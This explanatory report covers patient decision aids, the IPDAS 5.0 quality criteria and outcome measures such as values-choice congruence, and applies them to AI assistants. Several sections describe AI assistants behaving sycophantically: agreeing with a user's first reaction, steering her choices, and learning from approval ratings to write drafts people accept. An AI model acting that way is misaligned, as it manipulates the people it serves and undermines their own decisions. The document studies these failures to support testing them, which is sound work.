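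Eight of the 12 models were within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Every dilemma states what the patient, or someone speaking for him, wants, so a low weight for autonomy means these models were much more likely to recommend something else.

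The percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the options are labelled. When eight physicians labelled the options from scratch, they agreed with one another only 59% of the time, and using their labels changed the top value for six of the 12 models. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, with GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still furthest away. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, funded part of the research, but this does not seem to have biased the results in its favour. The physicians came mainly from academic hospitals, and the dilemmas offered no option to ask the patient anything or seek a compromise. All the models in both studies are at least several months old, and their successors may have different priorities.

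Shared decision-making would give the patient's view the most weight in decisions on which doctors disagree. A model that presents its answer as the medical recommendation hides that disagreement. It could instead say, "Doctors differ on this. I'd lean towards treatment at home, because you said you would rather be with your family than gain a few weeks." The patient would then know which value the advice depends on and could reject it.

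### An assistant's influence on its users

An assistant can influence people without a doctor's physical presence. The "doctor" in Meinhardt's experiment was a still drawing and a recorded voice. But participants took the speaker for a physician, and they might have given a chatbot's opinion less weight.

Assistants also influence people without appearing to advise them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, users who answered questions before receiving a recommendation read it less carefully and accepted more of its faults. A finished letter is closer to a pronouncement than an offer, because the user has to object if she wants something else. An open recommendation would give the woman writing to her sister more to argue with, because she could see where the assistant might have misjudged what matters to her. The assistant could write, "You said you're worn out and you don't want a row,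 so I'd ask her for two weekends a month and leave the care home for later."

A reason can still persuade unfairly, because a fluent assistant could find something in the user's words to support almost any letter, and a reason that mentions her tiredness will feel personal whether or not it is a good one. She is safer if the assistant also gives the best reason against its suggestion, which here might be that two weekends a month will not help for long if their mother is getting worse.

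### Agreeing too quickly

An assistant that avoids imposing its own view can still do harm by agreeing with whatever the user says first, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain argues that assistants built to be easy to use drift towards agreement, and that decisions then get made on unexamined assumptions. He cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Excessive agreement is one possible cause, though the meta-analysis does not establish it.

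In Jain's example, a physics teacher asks an assistant for practice questions and wants the student to get at least 80% right. The student scores 85%, so the teacher prepares to move on. But the student can't explain why forces come in equal and opposite pairs, or use the idea in a new setting. The assistant has done what the teacher asked without questioning the assumption that a high score means understanding.

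Jain proposes that assistants keep track of the assumptions a decision depends on and mark each as draft, contested, committed or rejected. Before an important step, the assistant would raise any unconfirmed assumption that could change the decision. The user could still go ahead, but she would know what she was taking for granted. Jain accepts that an assistant that challenges everything would be a burden.

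In medicine, too, giving every man the treatment he first named would have been a poor way to fix the urologists' neglect of patients' preferences. Those first answers were guesses rather than decisions, because the men gave them before they knew whether they had cancer. Almost half of the men leaned towards surgery or radiation at that point.

An assistant's agreement does the most damage when the user has only just formed the wish. Suppose a woman writes, after a bad weekend, "My sister does nothing. Help me tell her I'm finished." A sycophantic assistant replies that her anger is completely justified and drafts a letter that says so better than she would have. She may have been angry for only an hour, but the letter makes her anger sound like a considered judgment on the past ten years. The assistant has only repeated her opinion, yet she is now surer of it without any new reason to be.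 The letter also leaves out her sister's side, because the assistant has heard only one account.

Developers could test for this fault with two versions of the request that give the same facts about the weekends and differ only in the user's first reaction. One would begin "I think I'm being unfair to her", and the other "I think she's being unfair to me". If the assistant tells both users that they are right, it is repeating their first reactions back to them.

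The user may be right about her sister, and an assistant that always defends the absent person steers people just as surely as one that always agrees with the user. The assistant can sympathize about the weekend without endorsing the user's judgment of her sister, and it can check the assumption behind the letter by asking, "That sounds exhausting. Does she know how much you're doing?" If the sister knows and has refused to help three times, the angry letter may be the right one to write.

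## Quality standards for decision aids and for assistants

To stop an assistant from steering or flattering its users, a developer would need an agreed standard to test it against. Patient decision aids have had one since 2006. In the early 2000s, groups around the world were producing more and more aids of unknown quality, and in 2003 researchers, clinicians and others set up the IPDAS Collaboration to agree on criteria. The collaboration is voluntary and has no central funding. It published the latest version of its standard in June 2026.

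### How the criteria developed

The first version came from a Delphi process, in which people vote, see a summary of the results, and vote again. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (2006) reports that the organisers invited 212 people, and 122 took part in the first round, rating each possible criterion from 1 to 9. In the second round, 104 of them voted on the original 80 criteria and three new ones. The organisers kept the 74 criteria that scored at least 7.

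Of the 122 first-round voters, 77 were researchers, 21 were patients, 14 were policy makers and 10 were practitioners. A simple count would mostly have reflected researchers' views, so the organisers weighted the results to allow for group size.

The long list was hard to use. According to the IPDAS Collaboration's *Resources* page, its members first turned the list into a 64-item checklist, on which a reviewer marked each item present or absent. In 2009 they published a scoring instrument with 47 items, each worth 1 to 4 points, and trained people to use it.

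A total score can hide serious gaps. *Development of a Web-Based Multimedia Patient Decision Aid for Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports that a recent aid scored 126 on 36 of these items, where the lowest possible total was 36 and the highest was 144. That is (126 − 36) ÷ (144 − 36), or 83.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Good marks on other items offset the website's lack of formal information on uncertainty, systematic citations to studies and a documented update policy.

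In 2013 the IPDAS Collaboration proposed minimum standards to deal with this problem. It asked 127 people from 16 countries whether leaving out a criterion would create a risk of harmful bias and affect patients' decisions. This is a stricter test than importance. For example, a worksheet for the next appointment may be very useful, but leaving it out doesn't make a patient more likely to choose surgery. The resulting list had 44 criteria in three groups. An aid had to meet every criterion in the strictest groups, however well it did on the rest.

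*Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update since then. In two rounds, 202 patients, policy makers, researchers and clinician researchers from 26 countries voted on changes based on newer evidence. A policy brief, *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025), explains the voting rules. At least 66% of each of the four groups had to consider a change important, so researchers could not outvote patients. An essential criterion also needed 66% agreement that it was essential for reducing the risk of harmful bias. Three proposals failed, including a requirement that aids give an expiry date.

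This process shows what experienced people believe will prevent biased decisions. It is weaker evidence than a trial comparing patients whose aids met a criterion with patients whose aids did not.

### Qualifying, essential and enhancing criteria

Version 5.0 has 71 criteria at three levels:

| Level | Criteria | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | 7 | Decide whether something counts as a decision aid at all. | It states the decision, says who it is for, and describes the benefits and harms of each option. |
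| Essential | 10, of which 3 apply only to screening | Reduce the risk of a biased decision. | It presents the options in a balanced way and says clearly who paid for it. |
| Enhancing | 54 | Might improve quality further. | It sets the options side by side and gives both survival and death rates. |

An explicit values clarification method is only an enhancing criterion, although Witteman and colleagues had recommended including one in decision aids. To qualify, an aid must either ask patients to think about which benefits and harms matter most to them, or describe what it is like to live with the consequences of each option. A leaflet can do either without scales or worksheets.

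The policy brief lists this decision without explaining it, but the definition of the essential level suggests a reason. An aid can be fair without an exercise, and trials have found only small benefits from exercises. A badly designed exercise can also add bias, as when the nurse's question about pain shifted the result towards surgery, so requiring one in every aid could do harm as well as good.

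The decision on uncertainty is harder to defend. Version 5.0 moved the criterion for describing the uncertainty around probabilities, for example by giving a range or writing "our best guess is", from the stricter level down to enhancing. Suppose an aid lists surgery as helping 80 in 100 patients and medication as helping 70. If the first figure comes from one small trial and the second from several large ones, the benefit of surgery looks more certain than it is, which is a form of bias. The essential requirement to use the best available evidence doesn't fully solve this, because the small trial may be the best evidence for surgery.

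A standard for assistants should probably keep uncertainty at the essential level, because a language model can write just as fluently about weak evidence as about strong evidence. Under version 5.0, the five AI-written endometriosis aids would fail at the essential level only for lacking dates and funding statements, not for leaving out uncertainty. One possible defence of version 5.0 is that ranges confuse readers who already struggle with percentages.

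### Certification and compliance

The IPDAS Collaboration cannot enforce its criteria, so that depends on governments and health services. Washington State included decision aids in a health care bill in 2007. Its Health Care Authority certified the first aids in the summer of 2016, according to the IPDAS Collaboration's *What's New* page. That December, the National Quality Forum, an American standards organisation, released national standards for certification.

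In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has its own *Standards framework for shared decision making support tools, including patient decision aids* (2021). It covers how developers should produce an aid and what the aid should contain, including a set of essential content standards. NICE also keeps a library of 29 decision aids, though hundreds exist.

*Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* checked 51 freely available aids against the seven essential criteria that apply to every decision. The aids met an average of 5.8 criteria, with a range of 1 to 7, and only 47% met all seven. The criteria met least often were giving an update policy (67% of aids) and stating the funding source (76%).

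The reviewers counted a criterion as unmet if they couldn't tell from the aid whether its developers had met it. Some developers may therefore have an update policy that they don't mention, but an unmentioned policy is of little use to patients. The figures probably overstate the quality of decision aids as a whole, because the review included only those that met all the qualifying criteria. Several reviewers had also worked on version 5.0, so they knew the criteria well but were not independent of them.

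Developers can easily fix some of these faults. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* describes a team that had nearly finished revising its aid when the new criteria appeared in March 2025. The team compared the aid with the list and made a few final edits. It judged that the aid then met all 14 of the general qualifying and essential criteria and 41 enhancing ones, and that five others did not apply. The team also asked two decision aid experts on its panel to check that it had addressed the criteria properly. This makes the result more credible than an ordinary self-assessment but less credible than an outside review.

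A decision aid that lacks only a date is much easier to fix than one that rests on poor evidence, even though each fails one essential criterion. Adding a date or naming a funder takes minutes, while searching for evidence and testing drafts with patients can take months.

### What the essential criteria would require of an assistant

A finished letter to the sister would fail the qualifying criteria because it neither states a decision nor lists options. That is not a problem if the user knows what she wants to say and only needs help with the wording. The essential criteria apply when the assistant presents her with a choice or makes one for her.

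A decision aid must use the best available evidence, and where possible that evidence should apply directly to the people using the aid. For a question about back surgery, an assistant could look up the current guideline and base its answer on it. There are no trials of letters about a parent's care, but such a letter may still depend on facts. If the user plans to tell her sister what a care home would cost, the assistant should find the fee rules where their mother lives, because another country's rules could make the proposal look far cheaper or more expensive than it is.

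Developers of decision aids must also describe how potential users helped to design or improve them. This criterion is newly classed as essential. According to *Systematic development of patient decision aids* (2021), developers have consistently underreported user involvement. An assistant's developer, rather than any single reply, could meet this requirement by publishing an account of who tried early versions, what they found difficult, and what changed as a result. Approval ratings would be a poor substitute, because a user may be pleased with a letter without realizing that the assistant made a decision for her.

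The requirement for balance applies to content and layout, as it does in a leaflet. Developers could test for it by adapting one of the enhancing criteria, which is to report whether undecided patients found the information balanced. They could recruit people who haven't decided what to say to a relative and, after they use the assistant, ask them which letter they thought it favoured. If most named the same one, the assistant would probably need changing, even if nobody had complained.

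A decision aid must give complete citations for its evidence. For an assistant, this has to mean that each source exists and supports the statement next to it. IPDAS 5.0 lists showing which section each citation belongs to as desirable but not required. That may be enough for a leaflet that experts have reviewed, but a user who gets an unreviewed answer with eight links at the bottom would take a long time to find the source for, for example, a statement about care home fees.

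A leaflet is easier to date than an assistant's reply, because a reply written today may rest on a guideline from last month or on text the model learned from years ago. Today's date alone would make old information look new, so the user would need the date of each source and, where the assistant answers from memory, the date its training data ends.

Readers of a leaflet need to know its update policy because the evidence changes while the text stays the same. An assistant can have the opposite problem, because its developer may replace the model, and last month's test results then no longer apply to what users get. In a useful policy, the developer would state how often this happens, which tests it repeats first, and when a hospital that has approved the assistant should check it again.

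The three criteria for screening decisions apply easily to health questions. An aid must describe what the test is meant to measure, what may follow from a positive or negative result, and what happens if screening finds something that would never have caused trouble. A man who asks an assistant only where he can get a PSA test may not know about that last possibility, so the assistant would have to mention it without being asked to meet the standard.

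### A new text for every user

These criteria depend on a reviewer being able to read what the patient will read. A printed aid has a fixed text and a date, so one certificate can cover every copy. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so the reviewer can read only a sample.

Suppose an assistant answering questions about a slipped disc leaves out the option of no further treatment in 2% of its replies. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen replies, the probability that she sees no such mistake is

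0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

She therefore has about a one in eight chance of concluding that the assistant never makes the mistake. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 replies, she would have to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If a million people asked the question, about 1,000 would get the faulty answer. The calculation also assumes that her test questions resemble real users' questions, which is hard to ensure when people describe their own lives in their own words.

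Conversations also make balance harder to judge. A leaflet should give every reader a fair account of surgery, but an assistant talking to a woman who has firmly ruled out surgery would annoy her by returning to it in every reply. If its tenth message were one-sided, a reviewer couldn't tell whether that was justified without reading the first nine. The same problem arose with decision aids that clinicians use during appointments. The IPDAS Collaboration cites a study which found that minimum standards were feasible, but that it was unclear whether they could apply to aids designed for use in a consultation.

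A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by having the assistant show an approved decision aid unchanged and then answer questions about it. This would work for a slipped disc if a good aid exists, though the answers would still be new text. It wouldn't help with the letter. A second program could check each reply before the user sees it. It could easily confirm that the reply includes a date and sources, but finding a missing option is harder because that requires knowing which letters the user could reasonably send.

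The most practical approach may be to apply some criteria to the assistant as a whole and others to its replies. The developer can publish its funding, update policy and account of user involvement once. Each reply should include the sources and dates it depends on. Assessing balance requires both a large sample of replies and tests with undecided users, and the published result should be a rate, such as how often the assistant left out a reasonable option, rather than a certificate of balance.

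### The rules that developers publish

Some AI companies already publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first published its *Model Spec* in 2024 and has revised it since, and Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for the Claude models in January 2026. Because both documents change, this section uses the versions in force in early 2026 for comparison.

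Both documents support the user's right to make her own decisions. The Model Spec bars the model from steering her to serve its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to respect people's choices about matters that are theirs to decide, though Claude may voice concerns. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

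On neutrality, the Model Spec makes an objective point of view the default, and the constitution calls for balanced information and reticence about personal opinions on contentious political questions. These rules were written mainly for public controversies. Whether a letter should ask a sister for help or suggest a care home is a private question, and an assistant could follow the rules about politics while always favouring the same version of the letter.

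The two documents give similar guidance on unclear requests. Under the Model Spec, the assistant weighs the drawbacks of a wrong assumption against those of asking, and can often attempt the task and state its assumptions. Under the constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible reading, interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. Either approach would allow a draft of the letter that begins with "I've assumed you want to ask for help."

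Both documents mostly treat an unclear request as a problem of finding out what the user wants, which is less helpful when she hasn't decided. An additional rule could require the assistant to tell her that the choice is open when several readings would lead to importantly different results and nothing she has said favours one of them.

Developers' rules also differ from the IPDAS criteria in who writes and checks them. Patients voted on IPDAS 5.0 as a separate group, and a third party can score an aid without its maker's help. An AI company writes its own rules and has far better access than outsiders to evidence of whether its models follow them. Published rules are still useful because outsiders can compare them with what the models do.

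### Labels for a model's values

Basu's experiment with patients' stated preferences was partly a response to a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels. Participants in a symposium on Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare proposed these labels, which would be similar to the nutrition labels on food. A label would show doctors and patients which values a medical AI system favours by default. It would separate values about individual care, such as how much risk to accept or how to weigh quality against length of life, from values about allocating resources, including those that come from the company's business model.

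The symposium concluded that no existing organisation had the technical, medical and ethical expertise to run such a labelling scheme, and that nobody had the measurements to put on the labels. Basu offers his results as a prototype. They suggest that a label with one number per model would mislead. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case but 3 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 2 in both. Claude and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average for aggressiveness, but Gemini rated its advice as riskier (3.0 compared with 2.5).

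Basu concludes that labels would have to be specific to a field of medicine. He tested only one case in each field, so his data can't show how detailed the labels should be. GPT-5.2 might have given a different score to another heart patient, in which case even a label for cardiology would be too general.

A label could also show how much a model's advice changes when a patient states a preference. Averaged over the four models, statements about risk moved the advice by 0.31 of the full scale, statements about quality or length of life by 0.28, and statements about autonomy by only 0.09. The models may still have responded to autonomy, since Basu measured only how aggressive the treatment was, and a patient who wants more control might get a longer list of options instead of a gentler treatment.

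Letting models describe their own values would be easier. Basu tried this with GPT-5.2, telling it to disclose its default leaning before and after it considered the patient's preferences. Its advice then changed slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Self-description might help a model respond to patients, but it would be a poor basis for a label. If a model's output can claim that it used a patient's values when its advice hardly changed, its description of its own leanings could be just as wrong.

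Instructions can also change the values a model applies. Basu cites work by Yu and colleagues in which a language model assessed the risks and benefits of the same case differently when told to take the viewpoint of different people involved. An insurer and a patients' charity could therefore build assistants on the same model that give different advice. The label would have to describe the finished product, including the company's instructions, and testers would need to repeat their measurements whenever the model or the instructions changed.

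### Who pays, and who gains from the choice

The remaining essential criterion in version 5.0 is that a decision aid must report clearly who funded its development, for example in a prominent statement in plain language. Stacey and colleagues list the rules against conflicts of interest separately, as enhancing criteria. Under these rules, the funder, the authors and their organisations should not stand to gain or lose by what patients choose.

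A company that makes spinal implants could pay for an aid about slipped discs, and the aid could still meet every essential criterion if it was balanced and named the company clearly. This may be too lenient, because admitting a bias can make patients trust the person more, as happened when surgeons told patients that they leaned towards surgery. A funding statement is most useful to reviewers, who know to look harder at how such an aid describes the implants. Since July 2018, the IPDAS Collaboration has also required members of its steering committee and working groups to declare their interests.

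The user would learn little about any one answer from a general statement that the assistant's developer is funded by subscriptions and investment. The developer usually has nothing to gain from whether she asks her sister for two weekends or complains about the past year. It may gain if she keeps talking to the assistant, which is a reason to watch for needless questions and flattery. It has a much more specific interest if the assistant suggests a care home and the home, or a directory that lists it, pays for the introduction. She would need to know about that payment when she reads the suggestion, because she is unlikely to look for it on the company's website.

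Advertising has made this a practical question. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would remain free of advertising. These are commercial policies that either company could change.

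Outside testers could check a promise that advertising doesn't affect an assistant's answers by sending the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements. They could then compare how often the replies to each group mentioned an advertiser or described its product more favorably than a competitor's. They would need many replies to detect a small difference.

Even if the answers passed that test, the page might not be balanced. Abhyankar and colleagues' definition of balance includes layout, and an advertisement is part of what the reader sees. For example, the assistant might give the woman writing to her sister an even-handed table of five possible letters, with an advertisement for a local care home directly below it. The text favours none of the letters, but the advertisement promotes the option in one of them with a photograph, a phone number and an offer of a free visit.

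## Measuring whether a choice fits the person who made it

A decision aid could meet every criterion in version 5.0 and still not help the people who use it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to study those people. They can't count how many picked the right treatment, because a preference-sensitive decision has more than one reasonable answer.

Patients' health afterwards is also an uncertain guide. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) compares such a decision to a bet, which people should judge by the odds and not by the result. If a patient chose surgery for good reasons, a rare complication doesn't make her choice any worse. Using health as the measure also means deciding for everyone that, say, a longer life is always better.

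*Are patient decision aids effective?* (Shaffer and Hulsey, 2009) argues that researchers gave up on health outcomes too easily. Of 35 early trials of decision aids, only seven measured health outcomes, and five of those found no difference. Shaffer and Hulsey want every trial to measure both whether choices are consistent with patients' values and how patients fare. A choice can be consistent with a patient's values and still rest on a bad prediction. For example, people on dialysis report a better quality of life than healthy people expect, so a patient could refuse dialysis in line with her values but underestimate how good her life on it would be.

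### The usual measures

Researchers test knowledge with factual questions, since people can feel informed without being so. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* describes a trial that used seven multiple-choice questions, including one on whether a positive result is the same as a diagnosis. Sepucha and colleagues found that researchers had written a new quiz for 36 of the 59 trials that tested knowledge, which makes scores hard to compare across trials.

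The Decisional Conflict Scale measures how the decision feels to the person making it. *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* traces it to O'Connor in 1995. The usual version has 16 statements about feeling informed, clear about values, supported, certain, and satisfied that the decision is a good one. *Exploring the Mediating Role of Decisional Conflict* gives the example "I know what options are available to me". Each answer scores from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and

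score = (sum of the answers ÷ 16) × 25.

If a patient agrees with ten statements, for 1 point each, and disagrees with six, for 3 points each, her answers add up to 28 and her score is 28 ÷ 16 × 25, or about 44 out of 100. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* treats scores below 25 as low and scores above 37.5 as high. A low score means only that the patient feels clear about her decision, and high scores are associated with putting the decision off.

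Researchers measure regret by asking people how they feel about a decision after they make it. They can also ask about regret in advance. Yılmaz and colleagues had participants imagine having lung cancer and asked them, "To what extent did regret play a role in your treatment choice?"

Values-choice congruence is the match between what an informed person says matters most and the option she chooses. To measure it, researchers find out what matters to her, record her choice, and work out whether another option would have fitted better. The five patients below are invented, and all have a slipped disc. Each rated quick relief and avoiding complications from 0 to 10 and took a seven-question quiz. Surgery is better for quick relief, and medication is better for avoiding complications.

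| Patient | Quick relief | Avoiding complications | Option that fits | Choice | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 | Surgery | Surgery | 6 |
| Beth | 3 | 8 | Medication | Medication | 3 |
| Carol | 8 | 5 | Surgery | Medication | 6 |
| Dora | 9 | 6 | Surgery | Surgery | 5 |
| Eve | 7 | 7 | Unclear | Surgery | 7 |

The calculation leaves out Eve because her ratings don't favour either treatment. Three of the other four chose the option that fits their ratings, which is 75%. If the researchers also require five right answers in the quiz, Beth no longer counts among the three, and the figure falls to 50%. If they require six, Dora no longer counts either, and it falls to 25%, although nobody's choice has changed. The mammography researchers acknowledge that their figure depends on cut-offs like these.

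Eve is the most important case here because she may not have formed a preference, and the calculation leaves out people like her. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* reports on 275 women. When counting informed choices, the researchers left out the 56 women who had a neutral attitude to the test. Patients like Eve are probably common. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, the median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable. A doctor who had to choose between the two for a patient could not tell from those ratings which one mattered more.

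Some researchers have used a looser method, counting a patient as a success if she passes the quiz, feels clear about her values and can name the treatment she wants. Sepucha and colleagues warn that an aid could raise the success rate just by improving knowledge and reducing decisional conflict, without matching treatment more closely to patients' goals.

### What the Cochrane review found

The largest body of evidence is in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. It covers 71 different decisions across 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants.

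People who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as people who had usual care to make an informed choice that fitted their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 40 in 100 patients would make such a choice with usual care, 70 in 100 would do so with an aid (95% confidence interval about 58 to 85).

The same ratio adds far fewer patients when few start out with a good match. From 10 in 100, it adds only seven or eight. It also can't apply where more than 57 in 100 already choose well, because the result would exceed 100. In a trial described in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, 92.7% of the comparison group made choices consistent with their values, which left little room for improvement. With the aid, 94.2% did.

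Stacey and Lewis's team rates the evidence on congruence as moderately certain. Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, explains that only a small set of the trials measured it (21 trials with 9,377 participants).

The evidence on knowledge is stronger. Scores rose by 11.9 points out of 100, which the review calls a large increase, though on a seven-question quiz it would be less than one extra right answer. Scores for being unclear about one's values fell by 7.9 points. Yılmaz and colleagues measured this with three statements, and a patient who moves one step on one of them, such as from "neither" to "agree", changes her score by about 8 points. Fewer people left the decision entirely to their clinician.

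Regret did not differ between the groups, which is reassuring because critics had worried that patients who take part in a decision would blame themselves later. But if aids lead to better-fitting choices, one might have expected less regret. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, a trial with patients considering a permanent heart pump, similarly found that knowledge and congruence improved while decisional conflict and regret stayed about the same. Regret may depend more on how a treatment turns out than on how well the patient chose it.

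Usual care in these trials could mean general information or nothing, so the results don't show that an aid is better than a thorough conversation with a doctor. Because the search for trials ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the evidence concerns leaflets, videos and websites far more than anything like a current assistant.

### When the aid has shaped the values

Congruence is a good test for a patient whose values are settled before she uses a decision aid. Shaffer and Hulsey point out that many people may not have settled values. If people construct their preferences when asked about them, then exercises meant to clarify values "may help to determine preferences — not discover them". A match between the values and the choice would then prove little, because the aid helped to produce both.

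Suppose 100 undecided patients use an aid that emphasizes pain. 90 then say relief matters most and choose surgery, while 10 say avoiding complications matters most and choose medication. Now suppose the same patients had instead used an aid that emphasizes complications, and the numbers were reversed. Congruence is 100% in both cases, even though at least 80 of the patients would have chosen a different treatment if they had used the other aid.

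Comparing the aid with usual care doesn't solve this. Patients without help may have vague values that are only loosely connected to their choice, so an aid that steered people firmly could do very well in a trial, and could even produce a ratio of 1.75.

A person's choice can also influence their values. In the experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, people who had not done an exercise ranked the treatments' features only after saying which treatment they preferred. Some may have ranked a feature higher because it supported the preference they had just stated.

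The problem is easy to exaggerate. A knowledge quiz has right answers whatever the patient's values are, and gains in knowledge are the best-supported result in the Cochrane review. Many patients also know before they see any leaflet that they dread an operation, and for them congruence measures roughly what researchers want it to measure. The doubt is about patients who were undecided, and a trial's overall average doesn't show how many there were.

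### Four ways to check

One check is to ask patients again later what matters most to them. According to RNAO, the professional association of nurses in Ontario, trials in the Cochrane review measured whether people's choices matched their values soon after they had used the decision aid. If a patient says one Monday that relief matters most and the next Monday that avoiding complications does, her first answer probably reflected a passing mood. If she repeats her answer, she may have a real preference, but she may also remember what she said or feel bound by it. She could also give the same answer because the aid had a lasting influence on her. The check works best before treatment starts, since people tend to get used to the treatment they have had.

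Researchers can also use the test for balance, in which randomly chosen groups get equally accurate aids that differ in, for example, whether they describe pain or complications first. If the groups choose differently, the presentation influenced them, but researchers still don't know which group chose better. Similar results don't rule out an influence, because the order might push some people towards surgery and an equal number away from it. The test would also miss a fault that both aids share, such as leaving out physiotherapy.

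A patient can also explain her choice in her own words, which is the best way to discover a misunderstanding. If she says she chose medication because it cures the disc for good, her doctor knows what to correct. Her explanation is weaker evidence of whether she was influenced, because people can make up reasons afterwards or repeat phrases from the leaflet. A reason the leaflet couldn't have supplied, such as needing to be able to lift her mother out of bed by June, counts for more because it shows that she has connected the treatments with her own life.

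Finally, researchers can ask whether a patient still endorses her choice months later. Sepucha and colleagues describe a disagreement about when to measure. Some researchers want to stop measuring soon after people use the decision aid, because a bad result makes people think worse of the decision in hindsight. Shaffer and Hulsey cite an experiment by Baron and Hershey in which people rated the same kind of decision, and the person who made it, more highly when it turned out well. Other researchers want later measurements because patients keep reinterpreting a decision long after making it. Late endorsement can show that a patient is at peace with her choice, which has some value even if it doesn't show that the choice was hers.

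Her endorsement would mean more if she knew how the aid might have affected her. Before the operation, a nurse could say, "This leaflet starts with pain. People who read one that starts with complications choose surgery less often. Do you still want surgery?" A patient who thinks about that and says yes has knowingly accepted the influence, though she may also be unwilling to reconsider a decision that took her weeks to make.

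### Telling steering from support

Patients who use a language model may choose differently from patients who make the same decision without it. Allen and colleagues argue that such a difference would not prove that the model steered them, because good support ought to change choices too. Some patients who had not understood their options would choose differently, for good reasons, once the model explained them.

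Allen and colleagues expect that, with good support, patients' choices would match their stated values more often. Patients would also question doctors' first recommendations more, consider alternatives more readily, and more often choose complex treatments that take some effort to understand. The paper also suggests that more patients might refuse treatment, because they would feel less social pressure saying no to a program than to a surgeon.

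None of these changes proves that the support was good, either. A model that favoured complex treatments would increase their use, and one that disparaged doctors would lead patients to question them. Measuring the match with stated values has the same circularity problem as before.

The proposed measures are therefore more useful than the list of expected changes. Allen and colleagues would assess whether

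- the choice fits values the patient had expressed earlier
- she keeps to it when she reconsiders
- she remembers the important facts, both at once and after a delay
- she feels that the decision was hers
- she can explain it by her own priorities.

They would also audit the model's wording, the order in which it presents options, and its follow-up questions. They have not tried these measures on patients. Using values that the patient expressed before the conversation reduces the circularity, but it would make a patient who learned something and changed her mind look inconsistent, and it would offer no comparison for a patient who had no view beforehand. A patient's feeling that the decision was hers is the weakest evidence on the list, because she would still feel that way if the model had successfully steered her.

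Suppose 60 in 100 patients choose surgery after reading a leaflet and 45 in 100 after talking to a model. Some of the difference may come from patients who had believed that surgery always works and now know better, which the quiz would show. It may also come from the model mentioning nerve damage at the start of every conversation. To find out, the developer could have the model mention nerve damage last for half the patients. If 60 in 100 of those patients choose surgery, the order explains the drop. If the figure stays at 45, the drop more likely comes from what patients learned, although the model could still be slanting the facts in some other way.

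### What observers see in clinics

Trials measure what happens when someone provides an aid. To study ordinary appointments, researchers have listened to recordings, and many use a scale called OPTION. As *Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients* explains, trained observers give the clinician 0 to 4 points for each of 12 kinds of effort to involve the patient, then convert the total to a score out of 100.

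*To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?* (Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues, 2025) reviews 29 studies of family doctors that used this scale or a five-item version. In the 21 studies of doctors without special training, the median score was 16, and all but one of the scores were below 30. A doctor would get about 16 on the 12-item scale by earning one point on eight items and none on the other four.

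Scores have not risen over time. The average was 21.7 in studies published before 2012 and 18.7 in those from 2013 onwards. Longer consultations did not score higher either, which casts doubt on the common explanation that doctors lack time. Training, decision aids and similar interventions raised scores by about 12 points, but Ubbink and colleagues found no evidence on how long the improvement lasts.

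The scale measures how much effort the doctor makes, so these figures are not percentages of decisions that were shared. Family doctors also see many minor complaints that offer little choice, and observers may differ in how strictly they score. Montori and colleagues, who used a much broader definition, found some form of sharing in most of the diabetes appointments they filmed. Even with these caveats, a median of 16 is low, so matching the average doctor at involving people would be a low standard for an AI assistant.

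Patients may not notice that they were left out of a decision. *Decision-Making in Multiple Sclerosis Consultations in Italy* compared observers' scores with patients' own views of the same appointments. Observers gave an average of 29.6 out of 100. Patients gave median scores of 75 and 73 on two parts of a questionnaire about how far the doctor had informed and encouraged them. But on the part about their own role in the decision, the median was only 25, and for three of its four questions it was zero. These patients apparently felt well treated but had seldom taken part in the decision, which they reported only when asked about specific things, such as whether they had given an opinion on the treatment.

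### Approval ratings and first drafts

A developer can easily collect approval ratings by asking users to mark replies as good or bad. But if the woman writing to her sister had no settled intention, her rating is like a congruence score taken just after the draft had shaped her values. A model trained to earn more approval will learn to write drafts that people accept, whether or not they would have chosen them.

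More specific questions would help, as they did in Italy. A developer could ask users whether they considered sending a different kind of letter, or who first suggested the main point. But users may not remember, and a direct experiment would give a better answer.

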